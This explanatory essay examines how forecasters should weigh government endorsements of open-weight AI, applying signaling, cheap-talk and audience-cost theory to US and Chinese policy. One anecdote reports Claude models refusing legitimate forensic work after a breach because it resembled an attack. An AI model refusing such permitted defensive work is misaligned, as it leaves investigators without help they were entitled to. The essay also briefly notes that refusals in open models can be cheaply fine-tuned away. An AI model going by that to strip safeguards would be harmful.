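# How forecasters should weigh official endorsements of open-weight AI

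## Open-weight models, official endorsements and forecasting questions

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Many governments say they like this practice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe governments "from Brussels to Beijing" as promoting it. An official endorsement is a public statement in which a government or its leaders support a technology or practice, here the release of open weights. Forecasters who put probabilities on future AI policy have to decide how much such a statement should affect their estimates.

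China and the United States have both endorsed open-source AI, but their later actions differed. China promoted it for years, then in October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The White House backed open-source AI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, summarised in TBPN Digest's *White House releases AI action plan* (2025). In August 2026 the White House left open models out of its new scheme for testing powerful models before release, according to sources cited in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

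Both the Chinese and American records are mixed. The Chinese draft excludes technology already in the public domain and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The American exemption looked uncertain within ten days. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, described preparations to bring open models into the scheme once they match the most capable systems. Whether the earlier endorsements were good predictors depends largely on which later government act the question is about.

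### What open weights are, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs become useful. Training takes a great deal of computing, but running the trained model takes much less. Anyone who has the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Some models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

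The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end are closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which users can query but whose workings stay private. At the other end are fully open-source models, whose developers disclose the training data, training code and weights. Open-weight models sit between them. Outsiders get the weights but not the training data and code, so they can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

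Officials and journalists often write "open source" when they mean open weights. The TBPN Digest summary of the Action Plan, for instance, presents Meta's Llama as a possible American "open-source" champion, though Llama is an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that calling such releases "open source" overstates how transparent they are. A forecasting question about "open-source AI", read strictly, would also exclude most of the models under debate.

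Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can copy and redistribute them indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them. Licence terms help only a little. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway, which *Beyond the Binary* cites as evidence that access matters more than legal wording. A government that changes its mind can therefore act on the next model, or on the companies that host and sell services around existing ones, but it cannot withdraw models already released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that export controls can still work after publication only at the right chokepoints.

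The capability of open-weight models also matters, because officials worry mostly about the strongest ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A single reading can mislead because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Among the major releases since 2024 that Raschka lists, the lag at launch has ranged from roughly two to six months, with no obvious trend.

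Other measures give somewhat different answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used its own index to put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Hedlin quotes a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute of four to seven months for hacking ability. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. One plausible reason is that public test questions end up in training data, which would inflate open models' scores on public benchmarks. Raschka counts only models that the public can use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer than 93 days.

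### Why governments favour open weights, and why they fear them

American advocates press the competition argument hardest. Brookings holds that people around the world will adopt the best models whatever their country of origin, so domestic rules that penalise open models would give that market to other countries. It also warns that if a few closed providers dominate American AI, they may capture their regulators.

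Open-weight models also offer sovereignty. A ministry, bank or university that hosts a model on its own machines keeps its data there, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. This appeals most to countries with no leading AI laboratory of their own, but it also attracts companies everywhere.

Influence abroad is a foreign-policy argument for open-weight models, closely tied to the argument about competition. Hedlin notes that most capable open models are Chinese and that they are often cheaper than closed ones, and argues that if America retreated, China would supply the rest of the world, with weaker safety standards. Hedlin wants Washington to spend tens of billions of dollars on American alternatives.

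Open-weight models raise fears of misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. This takes little expertise or money. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and mention OpenAI's gpt-oss in particular. OpenAI delayed that release for extra safety tests and trained the model to do malicious tasks before deciding that it added no substantial danger. Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have appeared since. Such versions could do more as open models improve. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a finding that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users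 received the update.

Brookings answers with a good anecdote. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's investigators first tried Claude models, which refused much of the forensic work because it resembled an attack. The investigators then completed the work with an open model. The case shows that safeguards can get in defenders' way, but it doesn't settle much about release, since a closed developer can relax refusals for vetted defenders and later restore them, which isn't possible once a model is on thousands of hard drives.

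The case for openness depends on rivals and stays strong as long as China leads, but the case against it gets stronger with each more capable release. This difference is important for forecasting because an endorsement from July 2025 applied to the models that existed then or that officials could imagine, which were much weaker than the ones people can download now.

### Kinds of official statement

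Official statements differ in who backs them and in what it takes to reverse them, but news reports tend to describe them all as "the government's position".

A leader or adviser can make a remark without anyone else's agreement. In mid-2025, *Beyond the Binary* cited a senior White House adviser's public statement as a sign of growing American support for open weights, although no enforceable American rule governed them at the time. A strategy document is more deliberate and usually commits several agencies to a direction. The AI Action Plan came with more than 90 follow-on actions, but the plan itself did not require anyone outside government to do anything.

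Spokespeople issue denials and reassurances to address a particular worry at a particular moment, and people often read more into them than the words contain. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) relayed the assurance that China's revision of its export catalogue was routine and not directed at any specific country. Even if that is true, the controls will still bind exporters.

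Anonymous briefings are often the earliest source, but they make it hardest to hold anyone to what was said. Most of what outsiders know about the American exemption came from them. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported on the same round of White House meetings as Axios and added that officials were already considering whether to include open models in the framework, which a reader who saw only the headline about the exemption would have missed.

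A draft rule has a text, a responsible ministry and a date. China's proposed catalogue would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list across all sectors, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministry can still change it after public comment, but a draft can have immediate effects. Exporters had to start registering certain overseas transfers on the day the ministry published this one.

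Laws and other formal acts come last, and they vary in how binding and durable they are. Under the June 2026 executive order behind the American testing scheme, the government may ask developers for up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies take part voluntarily. A president can also cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's order on AI safety. A statute such as the European Union's AI Act is much harder to remove, because legislators have to pass another one.

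A policy reversal is a binding or enforced government act that contradicts one of that government's earlier public positions. Hostile speeches and proposals that a ministry has yet to finalise do not count.

### What a forecasting question is

A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. Its resolution criteria define what counts as "yes" and which source decides, so that people can agree on the answer afterwards. For example, will a US federal agency publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before January 1, 2028, a final rule that bans publishing the weights of American-made models above some level of capability, or requires a licence to do so? The criteria would state that proposed rules and voluntary schemes do not count, and that the answer stays "yes" even if a court blocks the rule a week later.

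Whether the White House testing framework will cover open-weight models by the end of 2026 looks like a simpler question. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and it had still not done so when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. Two forecasters could therefore disagree about the answer on the closing day, each citing a press report. The question needs a named fallback, such as agreement between two specified news organisations, or should be replaced.

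A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable set of past cases, such as the share of announced technology policies that the same government contradicted within two years. Forecasters start from the base rate before considering any news, and much of the skill lies in choosing which cases are comparable. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the outcome will occur, divided by the probability of seeing it if the outcome will not. If governments that later restrict open weights praise them beforehand exactly as often as governments that never restrict them, the ratio is one, and another speech in praise should leave the forecast unchanged.

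### Several questions under one phrase

The question "Will the government turn against open weights?" is too vague to score as worded. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anybody could implement it. At least four different policies could count as such a ban.

Restricting domestic release means stopping a country's own developers from publishing weights. In the United States this raises a constitutional problem that the other policies mostly avoid. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections either way.

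China's draft uses export controls, which govern what leaves the country. Posting weights on a public website makes them available at home and abroad at once, so an export rule with no exception for open publication could also work as a release rule. A forecasting question about either kind of rule should state whether the other kind would also resolve it.

Use of foreign models is a separate question. The American exemption left policy on Chinese models undecided, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported, since a scheme of voluntary cooperation with developers was never suited to laboratories in a rival country. An endorsement of open weights can even be a sign that restrictions on Chinese models are more likely. A government that praises open weights because it wants American models to beat Chinese ones has a motive to restrict the Chinese ones, and warmer praise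 may indicate a stronger motive. Brookings supports open models and opposes a ban on Chinese ones, but an official who holds one of these positions won't necessarily hold the other.

Finally, public procurement covers what the state buys for itself. Hedlin wants agencies that benefit from self-hosted models to prefer secure American open models over closed ones, building on the Energy Department's existing Genesis Open Models Initiative. An agency could adopt that preference, or bar every Chinese model from its own computers, without changing what private citizens may download.

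Each of these also needs a capability threshold. China's draft targets top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose systems, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), and the change that PYMNTS described would affect American open models only at the frontier. A government can support nearly every open model and still restrict the few that worry it. Because the best American open model is about six months behind the frontier, the White House gives up very little by granting an exemption that ends there.

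## When a statement reveals or restrains: costly signals and cheap talk

A government's public support for open-weight AI can affect a forecast in two ways. It can give outsiders evidence of what the government wants, and it can restrain the government by making it less willing to restrict open weights later. These effects are easy to confuse because "they've committed to openness" can mean either. The evidence becomes outdated when the government's aims or circumstances change, but the restraint can outlast such a change as long as breaking the promise would still hurt the government more than keeping it.

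Economists and political scientists have built models of both, mostly with job applicants and armies in mind.

### Paying to be believed

The economist Michael Spence started with hiring, where an employer can't see how productive applicants will be and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. As Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains, he argued that able applicants can set themselves apart through their schooling. Suppose a degree raises pay by 2 units, and the effort of earning it costs an able student 1 unit and a weak student 3. Only able students will enrol, so the employer can rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful for the job. If the degree cost both kinds of student 1 unit, everybody would enrol and the employer would learn nothing from it.

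Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this to states and distinguished two ways a leader can make a threat or promise believable. A leader sinks costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. The money is gone whatever happens next, so spending it doesn't alter the later decision and only shows that the leader cared enough to spend it. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only to backing down, typically by publicly committing in front of people who will punish a retreat, and this does alter the later decision. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars in the field had often confused.

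In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, which seems unrealistic. The result depends on the assumption that leaders choose how large a cost to take on, so a weak signal reveals a weakly committed leader. A government that endorses open weights in a strategy document doesn't have that choice. Its voters, companies and allies determine the penalty it faces, which may be close to nothing.

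### Four ways to pay

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) notes that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the sender's later conduct. Sunk costs fall immediately, whatever the sender does later, while tied-hands costs fall later and only if the sender reneges. Quek adds the two other combinations, which nobody had studied systematically. Instalment costs fall later regardless of conduct. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host, construction is a sunk cost and decades of upkeep are instalments. Reducible costs fall immediately, but the sender recovers some of them by keeping its word. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters has spent the money either way, but the shelters would reduce its losses in a war, which makes its threat to fight more believable.

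All four have counterparts in open-weight policy. A president who promises on television never to require a licence for publishing weights ties their own hands if someone will punish them for breaking the promise. A cash prize for developers who have already released their weights is a sunk cost, because paying it does not make the next release harder to restrict. An annual payment to a laboratory that finds and patches flaws in published models is an instalment cost. Quek warns that some instalments are promises the sender can break, so a five-year contract with no exit is a much stronger signal than a budget line that the legislature has to renew every year.

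Moving ministries from closed models to self-hosted open ones is a reducible cost. The government pays for the migration up front and earns the money back through lower fees, but only while developers can keep publishing better weights. If it restricts release, it loses the return on that spending.

Quek tested the mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. The text gave the threat a price in one of the four forms, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Readers then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were these:

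| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost did not raise belief for three of the four mechanisms, though the dips at cost 2 could be chance. Only reducible costs raised belief at both cost levels. Instalments did worst, with no statistically clear gain over a free threat even at the full cost.

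Figures are comparable only within a row. The cheap-talk threat is the same in every row, yet readers rated it anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45, presumably because the descriptions differed in wording.

The table also records what people believe about threats of war, while a forecaster wants to know what governments do about promises on technology. An earlier experiment by Quek, from 2016, shows that belief and conduct can differ widely. Players assigned high resolve sank costs more often, so the signal carried information, but the players who received it backed down equally often with or without it. By contrast, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that members of the Israeli parliament, like the public, took both sunk costs and tied hands as signs of resolve.

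Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University. Their examples of tying hands include unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. Sunk costs include licensing and registration requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. They class sustained verification of AI systems and tools for tracking the chips in data centres as instalment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. They examine three cases: military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models.

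This is useful as a checklist, but filing policy statements under tying hands assumes that they bind the government, which is what a forecaster needs to establish. A policy statement ties a government's hands only if some audience would notice a breach and punish the government for it. Otherwise it is cheap talk, however solemn the occasion. Licensing is also an awkward example, because a licence requirement for models would itself restrict open weights, and companies would bear much of the cost.

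Public statements can have costs that governments didn't intend. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner note that American talk of democratic AI can strain relations with partners who don't share those values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. Similarly, a government that spends years urging other countries to build on its open models may unintentionally create a penalty for restricting them.

### A small model of an endorsement

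The following illustrative model uses invented numbers and has two kinds of government. A sincere government will never want to restrict open weights. An opportunistic one likes open weights for now but would restrict them if events made that worthwhile.

Either kind gains B from being believed, because developers invest and allies adopt the country's models. With probability q a shock arrives, say a serious cyberattack that relied on a published model, and restriction is then worth R to the opportunist. An opportunist that has endorsed open weights pays a for breaking its word. (The penalty a can come from public opinion, law, money or organised interests, which later sections take up.)

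After the shock, an opportunist that has endorsed gains R − a by restricting and nothing otherwise, so it restricts if R exceeds a. One that has kept silent gains the full R by restricting, so the expected value of silence before the shock is q × R. The expected value of endorsing is B, plus q × (R − a) if the government would later restrict. An opportunist therefore endorses when B is greater than q times the smaller of R and a.

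With q = 0.2 and R = 10, the outcome depends on B and a:

| B | a | q × smaller of R and a | The opportunist before the shock | The opportunist after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | endorses | restricts, breaking its word |
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 | stays silent | restricts, with no promise to break |
| 3 | 12 | 2.0 | endorses | keeps its word |

A sincere government endorses in every row because it never expects to face the penalty. When a is 3, the opportunist also endorses and then reverses, so an endorsement neither reveals which kind of government made it nor prevents a reversal. When a is 8, only the sincere government endorses, so an endorsement reveals sincerity. When a is 12 and B is 3, both kinds endorse again. Outsiders can't tell them apart, but they don't need to, because the penalty keeps the opportunist from reversing.

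Suppose half of all governments are sincere. Before anyone speaks, the chance that a given government will restrict open weights is 10 percent (half of 0.2). With a at 3, an endorsement leaves that chance at 10 percent. With a at 8, it falls to zero for governments that endorse and rises to 20 percent for those that stay silent, so the average is still 10 percent. With a at 12 and B at 3, it is zero for every government. An endorsement that only reveals sincerity helps forecasters tell safer governments from riskier ones but doesn't change how many eventually restrict, while one that restrains governments lowers that number.

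In this example q × R is 2, so a government whose benefit B from being believed exceeds 2 will endorse however large the penalty is. A country that badly wants developers to build on its models has a strong reason to praise openness whether or not it is sincere, so its praise reveals little.

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, reached a related result in a much fuller model, in which two states bargain over something they can divide. A weakly resolved leader can copy a determined leader's public commitment to get a better offer. To distinguish itself, the determined leader has to commit to so much that no deal is possible, and war follows. When commitments make war less likely in their model, both kinds of leader make the same moderate commitment. It raises the lowest offer the weakly resolved leader will accept but doesn't change the lowest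 offer the determined leader will accept. The other state then gains less from making a low offer, so it is more willing to make the high offer that either kind of leader would accept. They conclude that public commitment generates resolve rather than revealing it, which is close to the bottom row of the table.

Shocks of the right sort do happen, but they don't all push policy the same way. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* calls the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 a "strategic shock", after which policymakers came to see openness as a cheap way for adversaries to catch up. Six months later, the White House endorsed open-source AI in its Action Plan. The shock may have raised both R, the value of restricting, and B, the value of having other countries adopt American open models.

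Two of the model's assumptions are shaky, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) names both problems. The paper examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One problem is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look small beside the stakes later. If R rises from 10 to 20 in the bottom row, the government still endorses (3 is more than 0.2 × 12) but now breaks its word after a shock, because 20 is more than 12. R probably does rise as open models become more capable, so a promise that would have held in 2025 may not hold now.

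The type shift problem is that governments change their minds and their staff. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an opportunist replaces a sincere government before the shock. With the penalty *a* at 8, the risk that a government that endorsed open weights later restricts them is 6 percent instead of zero, even if the successor faces the full penalty. If the public forgives a new leader for dropping a predecessor's promise, a penalty of 12 won't rule out a later restriction either.

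### When free talk still informs

A statement can be informative even when the speaker would lose nothing by going back on it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines such talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, and gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one undemanding one. If Sally would hate the demanding job if she had low ability, she will describe herself truthfully and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she would want it whatever her ability, her claim to high ability gives Rayco no information. Listeners should therefore ask whether the speaker would want them to believe the claim even if it were false.

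MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes explain that a speaker can reveal everything to a listener with identical interests, but that when their interests are directly opposed, talk is no more informative than random noise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that when interests are partly aligned, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

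A textbook version of their model shows why. Let t be a government's tolerance for open weights, from 0 (it will restrict them at the first excuse) to 1 (it never will), with every value equally likely. Developers want to plan around the true t, but the government wants them to plan around t + 0.1 because a little extra confidence brings extra investment. If governments made exact claims, they would overstate t and developers would learn to discount what they said. Developers can still learn something if governments choose between two vague claims. Governments below 0.3 describe themselves as cautious, and developers plan around that group's average, 0.15. Governments above 0.3 describe themselves as supportive, and developers plan around 0.65. A government at 0.25 would like developers to plan around 0.35, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it describes itself as cautious. If the government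 instead wants them to plan around t + 0.25, developers can learn nothing from its statements.

"Cautious" is more informative than "supportive." Seventy percent of governments say "supportive," including some barely above the threshold, so the word raises the developers' estimate from 0.5 to just 0.65. Only the 30 percent most likely to restrict say "cautious," which lowers the estimate to 0.15. When a government has reason to sound enthusiastic, a hedge in its endorsement should shift a forecast more than the praise does.

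Farrell and Rabin add two tests for talk about plans. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", from someone who wants company at dinner, is both. "We will leave open weights alone" is at best self-committing. If developers believe it and build businesses on open models, restriction becomes more painful for the government. But it isn't self-signalling, because a government that secretly planned restrictions for next year would also like developers to keep publishing this year.

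Theorists disagree about messages of this mixed kind. Robert Aumann argued that listeners should disregard them. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that such talk helps anyway, partly because people lie less than game theory suggests they should. Patell and Guest similarly regard diplomatic assurances as noisy evidence with some value, especially when officials stress the same goal consistently over time. This favours judging a government's support for open weights more by how long and how widely it has repeated that support than by how warmly it expressed it on one occasion.

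### Developers and security agencies in the same room

Most endorsements reach at least two audiences. Developers want to hear that publishing weights will stay legal, and security agencies want to hear that the government will act against dangerous models. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second listener can make a speaker either more honest or less honest. In one of their examples, a politician who wants votes from both liberals and conservatives will privately claim to side with whichever group is listening, so neither group should believe the claim. In public, the incentives to please each group may cancel out, leaving the politician with no reason to lie.

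Here is a version for open weights, again with invented numbers. The government wants developers to expect openness and its agencies to expect restriction, whatever it plans. Convincing developers of openness is worth 3 if openness is the plan and 1 if it isn't, and convincing the agencies of restriction is worth 3 if true and 1 if false. The government always promises openness when it talks to developers alone. In public it has to choose one message, and the truth is worth 3 while a lie is worth 1, so both audiences can believe what it says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

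Now suppose a false belief in openness is worth 5 to the government, perhaps because the country is in a race to attract developers. A government that plans restrictions will then also promise openness in public, so nobody learns anything from the promise. This happens even if the government would have told its agencies the truth in private, a case that Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A reliable leak from a closed meeting may then be more informative than the speech, though an official who briefs journalists anonymously is usually still talking to the public.

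All this assumes that nobody can check the claim. *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that mutual discipline disappears when the speaker can prove what it says. The unverifiable case is the right one for endorsements, because a government can document its past spending on open models but can't document what it will want in the future.

A speaker may also prefer to stay vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and wants to keep both. Both will stay if they are unsure who will get it, but the loser will leave if the boss tells them, so the boss says nothing definite. A government is in a similar position if developers go on publishing until they hear that restrictions are coming and agencies go on waiting until they hear that none are. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports a possible example. In a speech at the World AI Conference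 in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged listeners to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and also warned about how AI was advancing. The speech could have reassured both developers and security officials. That is a reason not to put much weight on the encouragement alone, even though the ambiguity may not have been deliberate.

A purely symbolic endorsement of open weights deserves more weight if it visibly annoys the security agencies and the government repeats it anyway, because the government has then at least shown that it is willing to annoy them. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster 2020) examines public acts that require no sacrifice and change nothing, including symbolic executive orders, as possible attempts by politicians to show a group that they share its preferences.

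### Forecasts and promises in strategy documents

Central bank statements raise the same problem of interpretation. When interest rates are near zero, a bank can't cut them much further, so it talks about future rates instead. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, divide such talk into two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, only forecasts what the bank expects to do. Odyssean guidance publicly commits the bank to a future action. It is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A conference draft of the paper, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, defines Odyssean guidance more precisely as a promise to depart from the bank's usual policy rule. The bank will be tempted to break such a promise because the rule describes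 what it would otherwise prefer to do.

The same statement can be a forecast or a promise. "Rates will stay low for two years" may mean that the central bank expects a weak economy, which is bad news, or that it will hold rates down even after the economy recovers, which is good news. Private forecasters had puzzled economists by growing more optimistic when Federal Reserve announcements pushed expected rates up, although higher rates should slow the economy. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) attributes these responses entirely to Delphic guidance, meaning that people took the announcements as news about the economy. It leaves open whether the Federal Reserve has also managed to convey Odyssean promises.

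A national AI strategy that supports open weights usually gives its reasons, such as faster innovation or influence abroad. Read as Delphic guidance, it means that the government expects to favour open weights while those reasons hold. An Odyssean statement would bind the government even when it regretted the commitment, for example "No agency will require a licence to publish model weights before 2029, even after a serious attack that made use of a published model." Such statements are hard to find, and Reiter (2025) offers an explanation in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, arguing that states have generally avoided tying their hands, during the Cold War and since, because they want to stay free to keep out of the wrong war. The argument applies less strongly to open weights, because a mistaken promise about them would do far less harm than a mistaken war. Still, an official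 who worries about what the next model might do has a similar motive to keep the option of changing policy.

So forecasters should treat a strategy document as Delphic unless its text covers the bad case. This also affects the penalty, since a government that only gave reasons can claim, when those reasons lapse, that it has broken no promise. The forecaster's job is then to list the conditions behind the endorsement and check whether they still hold. For an endorsement from mid-2025, these would include China's lead in open models and the limited damage an open model could do in the wrong hands. In late 2026 China still led, but the potential damage was no longer limited.

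## Audience costs: how a public promise can become expensive to break

The model of endorsements in the previous section included a penalty for breaking a promise but didn't specify who would impose it. It could be voters or another group that sees a leader make a public commitment and then abandon it. Political scientists call this kind of penalty an audience cost, and they developed the idea to explain why some threats in military crises are believable even though war would hurt both sides.

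### Two leaders and a rising price

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side hopes the other will give up first. Two states want the same prize, say a border province. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and refusing to move counts as escalating. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) restates the payoffs. If either leader attacks, both states bear the cost of war. If one backs down, the rival takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the dispute became public. Each leader knows their own state's cost of war but can only guess the other's.

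Suppose a state would lose 4 units by going to war. Its leader would rather back down than fight while the audience cost is below 4, and would rather fight once it is above 4. As the weeks pass, the audience cost rises above 4 for more leaders. If neither leader has backed down by a date called the horizon, neither will, and they fight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 4.5 to each side and a state's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A democratic leader's audience cost rises by 2 a week and an autocrat's by 1. If the autocrat holds out a little longer after t weeks, his audience cost keeps rising at 1 a week, but if the democrat yields in that time, he wins the prize and avoids an audience cost of t. The autocrat is indifferent between holding out and yielding only if the democrat yields at a rate of 1/(4.5 + t) a week. At that rate, the share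 of democratic leaders still holding out after t weeks is 4.5/(4.5 + t). The share who would by then rather fight than back down is 2t/10. Both shares are 0.6 at t = 3, so the horizon is three weeks.

By then a democratic leader would face an audience cost of 6 for backing down, so the 60 percent of democrats whose cost of war is below 6 never back down. An autocrat would face an audience cost of 3, so only 30 percent of autocrats never back down. Both sides hold out in 18 percent of crises, and those end in war. The autocrat backs down in about 63 percent of crises, and in nearly half of those he does so at the start, before any audience cost has built up. The democrat backs down in about 19 percent.

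Fearon's general result is that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Visible military strength has no direct effect on who yields once the crisis begins, because both sides already considered it when they decided to start. He concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

Özyurt got a different answer by assuming that some leaders will never back down and that nobody can identify them in advance, so ordinary leaders can bluff by imitating them. An ordinary leader whose audience cost grows slowly yields sooner, so a leader with a slow-growing cost who is still holding out after several weeks is more likely to be truly stubborn. If the prize is worth half the cost of war, the side whose audience cost grows more slowly has the advantage once more than a third of leaders are stubborn.

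If a government could easily drop its support for open weights but keeps it through several incidents that would have excused a change, outsiders should learn more about what it wants than they would if a public promise made that support hard to drop.

### Why punishment is hard to find

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) describes a conventional view that nobody can measure audience costs, because leaders would foresee any costs large enough to notice and never back down. Some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science.

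In the 1994 model, some leaders do back down and incur audience costs, but these are mostly small. In the worked case, a democratic leader who backs down incurs an average cost of 2.1, although the cost reaches 6 at the horizon. An autocrat who backs down after the start incurs about 1.0 on average, although the cost reaches 3. A historian who averaged the recorded punishments would estimate audience costs at about a third of their full size, and the gap between the two regimes at 1.1 instead of 3.

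Schultz's *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) used a formal model and simulated data to show that this bias is general. Researchers can observe how backing down affects a leader's career only when a leader backs down, and leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid backing down. Direct tests therefore understate both the average audience cost and the difference between democracies and autocracies.

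The same problem affects a search through the history of technology policy for governments that suffered after dropping a promise, because the reversals on record are disproportionately those that officials expected to do them little harm. If no government has ever suffered for turning against open weights, the penalty could be zero, it could have been large enough to deter, or no government may yet have had a strong reason to turn. The best evidence that promises restrain governments would be a case in which officials had a good reason to restrict open weights and wanted to, but held back because of what they had said in public. Such a case would leave little trace outside memoirs and leaks.

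Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to avoid the problem by inferring audience costs from behaviour. Using monthly records of disputes between states from 1993 to 2007, they estimated what audience cost for backing down would best explain each country's choices. Raising a country's audience cost made it stand firm more often in 78 percent of the pairings, counting each pair of countries once in each direction. Democracy was only a fair proxy for high audience costs. A free press could raise them strongly, while a long-standing rival lowered them, perhaps because voters give leaders some leeway against an old enemy. Democracies with rivals had audience costs roughly similar to those of autocracies with legal provisions for removing the leader, such as China.

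These estimates depend on the model being right, since it would count any other reluctance to back down as an audience cost. Still, the finding on rivals suggests that a president who cited competition with China to restrict open weights might get the same leeway, whatever the White House had said before.

### Why an audience would bother to punish

Punishing a leader takes effort and may bring in a worse one, so theorists have had to explain why anyone would do it. Tarar and Leventoğlu list four explanations from the literature, which have quite different implications for open weights.

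Fearon suggested that audiences punish leaders who retreat from a threat because the retreat humiliates the country. Concern for national honour gives a government almost no reason to keep a promise about model weights, because nobody abroad wins when it licenses its own developers, and many voters would see the move as firmness.

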